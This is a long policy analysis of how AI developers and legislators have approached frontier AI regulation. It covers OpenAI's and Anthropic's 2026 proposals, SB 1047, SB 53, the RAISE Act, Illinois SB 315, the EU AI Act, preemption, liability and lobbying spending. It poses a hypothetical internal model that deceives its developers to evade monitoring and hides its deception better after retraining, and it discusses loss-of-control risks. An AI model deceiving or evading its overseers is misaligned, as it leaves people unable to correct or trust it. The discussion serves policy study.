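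On 2 June 2026, eight days before Anthropic published its aviation-style framework, OpenAI published a plan called "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI". OpenAI asked Congress to turn California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into a national law and build on them. Under the plan, CAISI would become permanent and, once it had enough expertise, would evaluate the most capable models before public release. Outside auditors would check each large developer every year, and certified assessors would report regularly on progress towards recursive self-improvement.

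OpenAI wanted the evaluation to be compulsory, but CAISI's role would be "not to approve or block deployments". CAISI would recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. The developer could then release the model anyway. The developer could also release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline, even because of a staff shortage.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) called the evaluator "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. She accepted that publicity and the threat of lawsuits would be enough for most purposes, and saw some value in keeping a single government censor away from new products. But she thought relying on them for the worst dangers was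 the weakest point in the design, because holding a company liable after a loss of control doesn't undo it. She also objected that the deadline would weaken the rule most when the evaluators were busiest, and suggested a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

The plan would be a poor safeguard if alignment proves hard. If CAISI found that a model was hiding its intentions, the company would decide what to do, under the same competitive pressure that supposedly made regulation necessary. The plan also asked companies to report critical incidents involving "deployed models", which might leave out the internal systems that worry many of their own employees. The regular assessments of internal use would only partly make up for this.

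OpenAI's later requests were stronger in tone. In September, Lehane asked for mandatory national rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, called for complementary national and international standards, common measurements and incident reports. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed capability thresholds. A regulator enforcing them would need the veto that the company had refused it in June, but the November statement didn't propose one.

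### Google DeepMind and the other developers

Hassabis's proposed watchdog falls between the two plans, because developers would eventually have to pass its tests before deploying a model in the United States. The tests wouldn't stop a company from training a model or using it internally. Hassabis had also wanted internationally agreed rules as early as 2025, according to Semafor.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, strongly opposes this approach. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him comparing it to the DMV, where Americans queue for driving licences. He warned that the agencies regulating aircraft and drugs take years to approve new products, and that China would win in the meantime. Amodei himself complains that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulation. But Hassabis suggested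 submitting models up to 30 days before release, and a law could set a deadline without automatically approving models if the regulator missed it.

Other developers have asked for less. Common Dreams judged Amodei's November outline more detailed and more explicit about limits than anything OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI had proposed. Meta and xAI have signed the White House Accord, which isn't a law.

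### Should a federal law replace state laws?

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about federal preemption, in which a federal law or order prevents states from applying their own rules. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz, wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. OpenAI's June plan would have Congress override state laws on frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework covering the same risks was in place. That would give companies one set of rules to follow, an advantage when several states are writing their own.

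Khan worried that preemption could come first, ending the state laws before the federal system could work. Congress can cancel state laws with a sentence, while CAISI would need years to develop its tests. Congress could easily avoid this gap by letting each state rule lapse only when its federal replacement is operating. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI doubts that Anthropic will fight for Amodei's version, because the company's lobbyists promoted a weaker industry draft in October.

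### Could the threat of lawsuits do the job?

Both companies would also keep developers liable, meaning they would have to pay for harm they cause. Amodei wants developers to remain responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed every safety rule. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants the new rules to complement existing liability law. OpenAI opposed blanket exemptions for companies that cause severe harm, though Khan pointed out that it hadn't said what standard of care would apply.

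Liability does too little to deter the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has, and nobody would be left to sue if a disaster killed everyone. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing $15 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $150 billion. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it listed its shares, its expected loss is at most $15 billion, a tenth of the expected damage.

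Another weakness of a reasonable care standard is that, if nobody knows how to align very capable AI, a company could use the best methods available and still cause a catastrophe. A court might find that the company had been careful. The careless decision would have been to build the system at all, and courts are not used to judging that. Amodei accepts that liability isn't enough without regulation.

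### What could a regulator do today?

The four laws that developers mention most often have all passed, and some are already in force. They give governments much more power to find out what a company is doing than to stop it.

| Law | Main powers | Dates | Could it halt training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require safeguards, and restrict or withdraw the model from sale. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; enforcement by the Commission since August 2026 | Not directly, but it could keep a model off the European market |
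| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. | In force since January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Duties are similar to California's. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Amodei groups it with the laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. | Passed in 2026 | Amodei mentions no such power |

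Suppose in January 2027 a company's researchers find that their newest internal model has been deceiving them to avoid monitoring, and that retraining only makes it better at hiding the deception, but the company wants to carry on.

California would probably find out. Under SB 53, a critical incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company would normally have 15 days to tell the state. If it didn't, an employee could report the danger with legal protection from retaliation. The state could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million for the missing report or for breaking the company's own published framework, which is a trivial sum for a frontier developer. It could not order the company to stop using the model. New York could also demand a report and would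 be in much the same position.

The European Commission has stronger powers, but they depend on the company selling something in Europe. The AI Act doesn't apply to research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission could do little about an internal model in San Francisco. If an older product had the same flaw, the Commission could demand changes or have it withdrawn. The threat of losing European customers might persuade a company to hold back, but one that expected its internal model to put it far ahead of its competitors might accept the loss.

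CAISI could test the model if the company agreed, but it couldn't block anything. The president might try to use emergency powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, and the company would probably challenge this in court. Otherwise, officials could publicise the danger and ask Congress to act.

### Does the government have people who could do it?

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, already evaluates some models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers. OpenAI's June plan lists what CAISI would need to evaluate every frontier model before release, including a permanent legal basis, steady funding, faster hiring, competitive pay and access to computers that can handle classified information. OpenAI wanted CAISI to take on new duties gradually, as it acquired the means to carry them out.

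Khan reported that a draft House bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan implied a budget of about $100 million a year. Anthropic raised roughly 800 times that when it listed its shares. Running the tests is fairly cheap compared with training a model, so she thought the main difficulty would be hiring experts, because the companies can pay them much more. Most of these experts have worked at frontier developers and may want to return, which makes conflicts of interest hard to avoid.

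A small agency could quickly fall behind. Suppose CAISI has three teams, each team needs six weeks per model, and the law gives the agency 60 days. If five developers submit a model in the same week, the teams finish three of them after six weeks and the other two after 12. Under OpenAI's plan, those two could go on sale before CAISI had finished testing them, while a rule that required approval would delay them by another month or so. Releases do come in clusters. Google alone released four models in about five weeks that autumn.

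More funding wouldn't be enough, because some of the tests don't exist yet. Khan noted that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, the dangers that matter most if alignment is hard. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop the measurements with the companies, which have much of the expertise. Khan thought the government should have the final say over them, since whoever defines the measurements largely decides what counts as dangerous. She also questioned the plan to create a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers and the government might build a capable team faster by doing the assessments itself.

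### Would Washington act in time?

The US administration has shown little interest in binding rules. An executive order in early June relied on voluntary checks before release, and the accord that Trump signed in September has no legal penalties. According to InfoCom, Trump has argued that China could catch up if American rules are too strict. To address this, Amodei proposes slowing China down as well, by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off remote access to data centres. Hot Air replied that his law would bind only American developers, and that a Chinese model released in November was already 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index. A single index is weak evidence of how close the two countries are, but politicians who oppose regulation will probably cite such figures.

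Congress may become more willing to regulate AI. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that the Democrats won the midterm elections and take control in January 2027. But Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A strong law would need his support or the votes of many Republicans.

Even a willing Congress might be too slow. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that another year or two of progress at the existing rate would probably bring what he calls powerful AI, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If Congress passed a law in the summer of 2027, which would be quick, and the agency needed a year to hire staff and set its thresholds, the rules would start to work in the summer of 2028, when, by Amodei's estimate, the systems they were meant to restrain might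 already exist.

If a group of AI agents that people could not control appeared six to 12 months after Amodei's September essay (between March and September 2027), the European, Californian and New York laws would all be in force. But no American regulator would have the power to stop the training that produced the agents unless the new Congress had acted within months of taking office.

Writing the rules can take even longer than passing the law. Khan cited a 2022 law that requires companies to report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies had to report. An AI law would have to define "severe risk" and "loss of control", which is harder than defining a reportable cyberattack.

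Congress could save time by writing the simplest rules into the law. A 90-day wait would require a definition of a significantly more capable model but not a large agency, and it could begin soon after the president signed the bill. The government could also license organisations such as METR as embedded evaluators, since some already work inside the companies. The capability thresholds would take longest because they depend on tests that researchers haven't developed. Congress could set a provisional limit and forbid companies to exceed it until the agency was ready. Developers would then have a strong reason to help the agency get ready quickly, whereas OpenAI's deadline rule would reward them if the agency was slow.

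### Should Congress ban superintelligence instead?

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that goes much further, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. According to Common Dreams, Sanders compared the situation to racing towards a cliff, where the driver has to brake rather than just ease off the accelerator.

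If alignment proves hard, the bill is a better fit than any of the developers' proposals. It would stop development first and let regulators work out the details later, so a slow Congress or an understaffed agency would prolong the pause, whereas under the developers' plans the same delays would let companies keep developing. The bill also doesn't require anyone to prove that a particular model is dangerous.

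The proposal also has weaknesses. Existing models already surpass people at many intellectual tasks, so the permanent ban would need a careful definition of superintelligence. Before a company trained a system, someone would also have to predict whether it would meet that definition. The temporary pause would end when regulations were ready, even if researchers had made no progress on alignment. And a US law wouldn't stop developers in China, although that objection is weaker if nobody can align superintelligence.

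Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argued in an essay on 30 November that regulating models one at a time is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They feared that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reported. This is a serious objection to Amodei's testing rule, because the government could act only after finding an unacceptable risk, and a regulator that couldn't recognise the risk would let the model through.

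The objection is weaker against his capability thresholds, because an agency that couldn't tell whether a model was safe could refuse to let the company train it. Such a law would in effect ban training above the threshold until researchers learned how to show that a model was safe. Congress would have to put this burden of proof on developers in the law itself, because an agency under pressure from the companies and the White House might set a much lower standard.

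## How did the companies respond when binding rules were proposed?

Two years before Amodei asked for a government power to stop training, California's legislature passed a bill that came fairly close to creating one. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic gave it lukewarm support, but only after legislators weakened it. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill. The state laws that followed are milder, and the companies have been much friendlier to them.

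### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer, before training such a model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol. The protocol had to say when the developer would shut the model down and address the possibility that the model might help create another dangerous one. An outside auditor would check the company every year from 2026, and the company would have to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general.

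The bill's most important rule banned developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a "critical harm". They also could not use such a model for anything except training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. Critical harms included mass casualties, or $500 million of damage, from certain destructive acts by a model with little human supervision. Using a model to write code for its successor is neither training nor evaluating that model, so the ban would probably have covered the internal research that now worries many employees.

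Under the June version, a court could order a full shutdown, including a halt to training, after a harm or if there was an imminent threat to public safety (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). The penalty for a first violation was up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. For a model that cost $1 billion, the maximum penalty would be $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under California's present law.

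The company in the previous section has an internal model that keeps deceiving the people who monitor it. Under SB 1047, the attorney general might have learned of this from an incident report, an audit or an employee, and could have asked a judge to stop the company using the model for research. The state would still have had to persuade the judge that the risk was unreasonable, against a company that knew far more about the model. But the bill would have given the state both information and a way to block a dangerous model before release.

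### Why OpenAI, Google and Meta objected

In a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opposed the bill (OpenAI, 2024). He argued that rules for frontier models affect national security and should come from the federal government, which has the expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. He said a "patchwork of state laws" would be worse for innovation and the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He pointed to existing federal efforts, including President Biden's executive order on AI and a bill to give the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, congressional backing.

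Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was slightly unfair, because Kwon did object to state officials enforcing rules about weapons of mass destruction. But he didn't claim that developers couldn't test their models, hire auditors or build a means of shutting them down. He argued that the federal government, rather than the states, should act, which would leave nobody with the power to act if Congress didn't.

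Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that a legislative analysis listed Google as opposed unless legislators amended the bill and Meta as having "concerns". By the time of the veto, both companies opposed the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Meta wrote to Wiener in June that no benchmarks existed for the safety tests he had in mind, and that the bill put "unrealistic obligations" on developers of open models, according to Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

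Meta's complaint about open models had some merit. Anyone can download an open model and fine-tune it by training it a little further. Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for the modified copy unless someone had used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to modify it. The Assembly committee noted that OpenAI's models begin to behave differently after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. A stranger could therefore remove a model's safeguards with very little training while Meta remained responsible for the modified copy. But if alignment is hard, this is also a reason to be wary of releasing open models, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

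Elon Musk broke with most of the industry by posting that California should "probably pass" the bill because of AI's risk to the public (Fortune, 2024). xAI's head of legal, Rob Keele, signed a statement of support with employees of other leading AI companies (Axios, *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, 2024). The signatories thought companies could feasibly test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, so not everyone who knew the technology shared Meta's doubts about testing.

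Companies could also oppose the bill through trade groups. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), on behalf of a coalition, asked Newsom to veto the bill and called its rules on checking customers' identities "industry-killing". Transformer reported that every major AI company, including Anthropic, was either lobbying against the bill or belonged to a group that was. It cautioned that companies don't necessarily share all of their trade groups' positions, so the companies' own letters are better evidence of what they wanted.

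### What Anthropic wanted instead

In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it didn't support the bill as written, but would if legislators made all the changes it proposed. It agreed that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a developer over inadequate safeguards before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic thought AI safety was too new for this, because researchers were still working out best practices. The company had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied it to a product, and it worried that officials would lock everyone into poor methods.

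Anthropic proposed that companies write and publish their own safety protocols, with the state mostly enforcing honesty about them. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. The state could still step in early against "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety". Anthropic also wanted to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident.

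Relying on liability makes sense for disasters that society can survive and learn from, but it is a poor safeguard against the largest ones. The exception for imminent risks may not help much if clear evidence of danger arrives too late.

In a smaller request, Anthropic asked that the bill protect whistleblowers only when they reported false statements about a safety protocol or a failure to follow it. A researcher who believed that the company had followed its protocol and was still building something it could not control would have gained no new protection for telling the state. The Markup (2024) noted that existing law mainly covered reports of lawbreaking. The final bill protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whether or not the company had broken its own rules.

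In August, legislators adopted many of Anthropic's suggestions. They dropped the planned agency and a perjury penalty, and changed the legal standard that developers had to meet, according to the Los Angeles Times article *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who still opposed the bill, thought the changes were more about appearances than substance.

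Amodei wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill was now about halfway between the original and what his company had asked for. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but that the company was not certain of this. Amodei was still uneasy that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred. This power was probably the most valuable one left in the bill if alignment proves hard.

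In the letter, Amodei also answered OpenAI's main argument, which Kwon happened to make the same day. He accepted that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle these risks, but he was concerned that Congress would not act in time.

### The veto and SB 53

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. He accepted that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on more evidence. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, called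 the veto a setback for the oversight of companies whose decisions affect public safety.

Newsom's point about high-risk settings suits a model that screens job applicants or advises doctors, but not a misaligned model, which could be most dangerous while doing routine programming inside the company that built it. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which also singles out models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. He may have minded the threshold less in a law that mostly requires disclosure.

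SB 53, with its self-written safety frameworks and 15-day deadline for incident reports, looks a lot like Anthropic's 2024 proposal without the added liability. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025. OpenAI didn't oppose it by name, but in August it had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. According to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, Silicon Valley no longer seemed to be fighting Wiener, and a Meta spokesman called the bill a step in the right direction.

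Trade groups were less supportive. An analysis that September by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the Chamber of Progress as an opponent and TechNet as opposed unless legislators amended the bill. It also listed late changes that weakened the bill. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, a change Anthropic had wanted in SB 1047. They also let companies withhold risk assessments of internal models from the public if they gave the state confidential summaries.

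If alignment is hard, those summaries could be the most useful part of SB 53, because officials might learn from them about a dangerous unreleased model, even though the officials couldn't stop it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act lost more of its force before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, and the final law is close to SB 53 and has no such ban. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York also dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiations in which the industry had a good deal of influence.

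OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed New York's signed law while asking for a federal one. Amodei later listed the New York law among those Anthropic had helped to pass. But their support at the signing shows only that they could accept the final version. In June, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had expressed reservations about the stronger bill. The bill originally gave the state the power to block a release, but the final law gives it only a right to information.

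In Illinois, by contrast, SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), but OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. It passed the House unanimously and the Senate with only five votes against.

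OpenAI's position on state regulation changed. In 2024 it told California that frontier AI should be a federal matter. In April 2026, Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told an Illinois Senate committee that the federal government was still well placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could "help create a de facto national direction of travel" by keeping their rules aligned.

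Anthropic had also changed its position. In 2024 it said that a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was too short and would distract the people dealing with them. But it sent representatives to the signing of SB 315, which sets a deadline of 72 hours, or 24 if somebody is in imminent danger.

OpenAI's change of position may be limited. The website anintent repeated a report that OpenAI had earlier supported a different Illinois bill, which would have shielded AI companies from liability for some catastrophes. That would fit with its support for audits, because an audit costs a frontier developer far less than a lawsuit over a disaster.

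The audits would add less than one might hope if alignment proves hard. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that the auditor only checks whether a company has followed its own framework. A company could keep every promise and still release something dangerous. The audits also don't begin until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), and the systems Amodei is worried about may already exist by then.

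### Who would check the checkers?

In its 2025–26 session, California's legislature also considered two bills about who should assess AI. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, began as a plan for the state to approve private organisations that would certify AI models, and to give some legal protection to developers whose models were certified. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow conduct rules.

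Anthropic and OpenAI have both supported the general idea of private oversight, but that doesn't commit them to either bill. Anthropic's August 2024 letter suggested private regulators with an incentive to prevent catastrophes, and the proposals that Amodei and OpenAI made in June 2026 both allowed for private assessors.

AB 1405 would make information about AI models more trustworthy and partly address TechNet's complaint about unqualified auditors, but it wouldn't stop a company from doing anything. The original SB 813 is harder to judge because certification could encourage careful work, but developers might choose the least demanding certifier. If nobody knows how to test for alignment, a certificate could protect a company in court without making its model any safer.

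### OpenAI and Meta in Europe

Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. In a paper it gave European officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. The draft that the European Parliament later approved did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, and placed fewer duties on their developers. It is hard to know how much OpenAI influenced the draft, since Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction.

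OpenAI was probably right that GPT-3 was too limited to do much harm by itself. But the argument depends on the danger coming from how people use a model, and a misaligned model could be dangerous even when people use it responsibly. The Act the EU adopted in 2024 took more account of this by placing extra duties on the most capable models, whatever their use.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice to help developers comply with those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, although Google warned that the Act and the code might slow AI in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act and must find its own way to show that it does.

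Signatories to the safety chapter make a surprisingly strong promise to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks, which include loss of control, to be acceptable. On paper, this commits even xAI to stopping development when the risk is too high, whatever its competitors do, but each company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. So if alignment proves hard, the code would give the Commission useful information, but the company would make the initial decision to stop.

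### Should Washington override the states?

In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate committee that he would create an agency to license the most capable AI systems and take licences away from companies that broke safety rules. Two years later he told another Senate hearing that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous".

OpenAI's written requests had also changed by then. In its March 2025 submission for the White House's AI Action Plan, it proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would give participating companies relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. Google also asked in its submission for federal law to override such rules.

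The House of Representatives went further that May, when it passed the budget bill containing the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Google, Meta and others were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei recalling in November 2026 that he had "publicly fought against" this attempt to block state laws without a federal law to replace them.

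The moratorium would have been harmful if alignment proved hard. It would have given federal officials no new information and no power to stop anything, and it would have blocked SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which at least require developers to give the states some information. OpenAI's proposal was narrower and offered some federal testing in return, but participation would have been voluntary.

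Trump took up the idea again in December 2025, when he told the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court. Newer proposals in Congress would combine preemption with some federal rules. Mowshowitz considers this an improvement and would accept preemption on matters such as deepfakes and content labelling, but not on frontier safety. If Congress adopted a weak rule that overrode state laws, and alignment then proved hard, no state could impose a stronger one. The companies remain divided, as Amodei wants a federal minimum and OpenAI wants a national standard.

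### The companies' positions compared

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI | What regulators would gain in a hard world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Sought changes, then cautiously supported | Opposed unless amended | Opposed | Musk cautiously supported | Information and a power to block, through the courts |
| SB 53 (2025) | Sought changes to how state rules apply | Supported | No clear public position | Cautiously favourable | No clear public position | Information |
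| RAISE Act, as signed (2025) | Supported | Supported | No clear public position | No clear public position | No clear public position | Information |
| SB 315 (2026) | Supported | Supported | No clear public position | No clear public position | No clear public position | Information, with audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed the safety chapter only | Information; the AI Act itself lets the Commission keep a model off the market |
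| Federal moratorium on state laws (2025) | Had asked for a narrower form of preemption | Opposed | Reportedly lobbied for it | Reportedly lobbied for it | No clear public position | Neither |

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the only state measure discussed here that included a power to block a model, and supported two that only require information. Anthropic supported all of the state measures in some form, but tried to narrow the blocking power in SB 1047. In June 2026, Anthropic asked for a federal power to block releases, which is at least as strong as the power it had tried to narrow two years earlier. OpenAI has not gone that far, and its own plan that month ruled out a veto.

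### Did the objections hold up?

The warning about a patchwork of state laws has mostly not come true for frontier safety. New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have created "essentially a national framework". Illinois lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) still describes an "emerging patchwork", and the laws do differ. For example, a company may have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in Illinois, but it can meet the shorter deadline everywhere.

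OpenAI's hope that the federal government would take the lead has fared worse. Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, a few months after Kwon cited it as a reason not to pass SB 1047. Congress had still not passed a frontier safety law by December 2026. Anthropic's letter had the more accurate forecast on this point. Kwon couldn't have known who would win the 2024 election, but legislators had good reason to doubt a plan that depended on Congress.

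Nobody can fully test the prediction that companies would leave California, because SB 1047 never took effect. Wiener replied at the time that leaving wouldn't exempt them, since the bill wasn't limited to companies based in the state. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still in San Francisco. That is only weak evidence about SB 1047, which would have required much more of them.

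Some complaints about the bill's drafting were correct, and legislators dealt with several of them. An early version exempted developers from most of the duties if they showed, before training a model, that it would lack hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The Assembly committee removed the exemption. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the August amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct".

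The most serious objection is that the science wasn't ready, and Anthropic indicated roughly how long it expected that objection to hold. In August 2024, it wrote that AI systems might enable serious misuse in as little as one to three years, and that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. Twenty-two months later, Amodei asked for a power to block releases, citing the cyber risks of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's change of position in 2026 therefore fits what it had said in advance, so it would be unfair to call it a simple reversal.

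Meta's version of the objection had no such date. Meta was largely right in 2024 that accepted safety benchmarks didn't exist, and there is still no agreed way to measure loss of control. If alignment is hard, researchers may not develop one before somebody builds a system that people can't control. In a July 2025 analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that waiting for stronger evidence might "make mitigation impossible" if AI advanced suddenly. None of the companies asked legislators in 2024 to hold back the most capable models until such tests existed.

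## Where did the companies' political money go?

The main ways AI companies and their executives can influence lawmakers are lobbying (paying staff or outside firms to persuade legislators and officials) and spending on elections. OpenAI and Anthropic both broke their own lobbying records in 2026. Far more money went into the November midterm elections, though much of it came from investors and executives rather than the developers.

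### Lobbying since 2024

Organisations that discuss specific laws with US officials must report their lobbying every quarter. The table covers the three companies in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October 2026 analysis by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.76 million | $2.1 million by the end of September | $3.75 million |
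| Anthropic | $0.72 million | $3.0–3.8 million | $5.64 million |
| Nvidia | $0.64 million | $4.9 million or $6 million (sources differ) | $6.04 million |

The earlier figures are rougher than those for 2026. Both developers' 2024 totals and OpenAI's 2025 total come from PowerMap (2026), an anonymous website. Anthropic's 2025 total is a range because it is based on figures for only three of the four quarters. Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that Anthropic's spending rose every quarter that year except the last, which limits how much it could have spent in the missing quarter.

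Even so, Anthropic's spending grew almost sixfold, from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.11 million in the third quarter of 2026. Meta still spends far more than either developer. According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, it spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company. It spent about $13.1 million in the first half of 2026. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $13.1 million in 2025, and Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of 2026.

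POGO calculated that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, and about $37 million since the start of 2024. But Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) noted that the companies' own reports for that quarter add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributed the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law and the other two use the one in the lobbying law. That makes Nvidia hard to compare with the others, but it doesn't explain why the same three figures would have two different totals. The companies' own reports, which the table uses for 2026, seem more reliable.

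### What the lobbyists asked for

A company's lobbying report lists bills and topics. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that readers can't tell from the list whether the company supported or opposed a measure, or from the amount spent whether it got what it wanted.

UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* reports that OpenAI lobbied in the third quarter on safety oversight, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, and antitrust protection for sharing information. OpenAI might have been asking for stricter or weaker assessments. Anthropic's lobbying topics included export controls, a children's online safety bill, and a bill about who should pay for data centres' electricity.

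Much of this lobbying has little to do with alignment. OpenAI also lobbied on copyright, where its opponents include the Recording Industry Association of America, which paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Anthropic spent a then-record $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, when it was fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

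A company can also lobby for a weaker law than its chief executive requests in public. According to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, Anthropic's lobbyists promoted a weaker draft than Amodei's in October. The company's lobbying budget would look the same whichever law it was lobbying for.

Supporters of stricter rules spent heavily on the elections, and POGO noted that some companies favour more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

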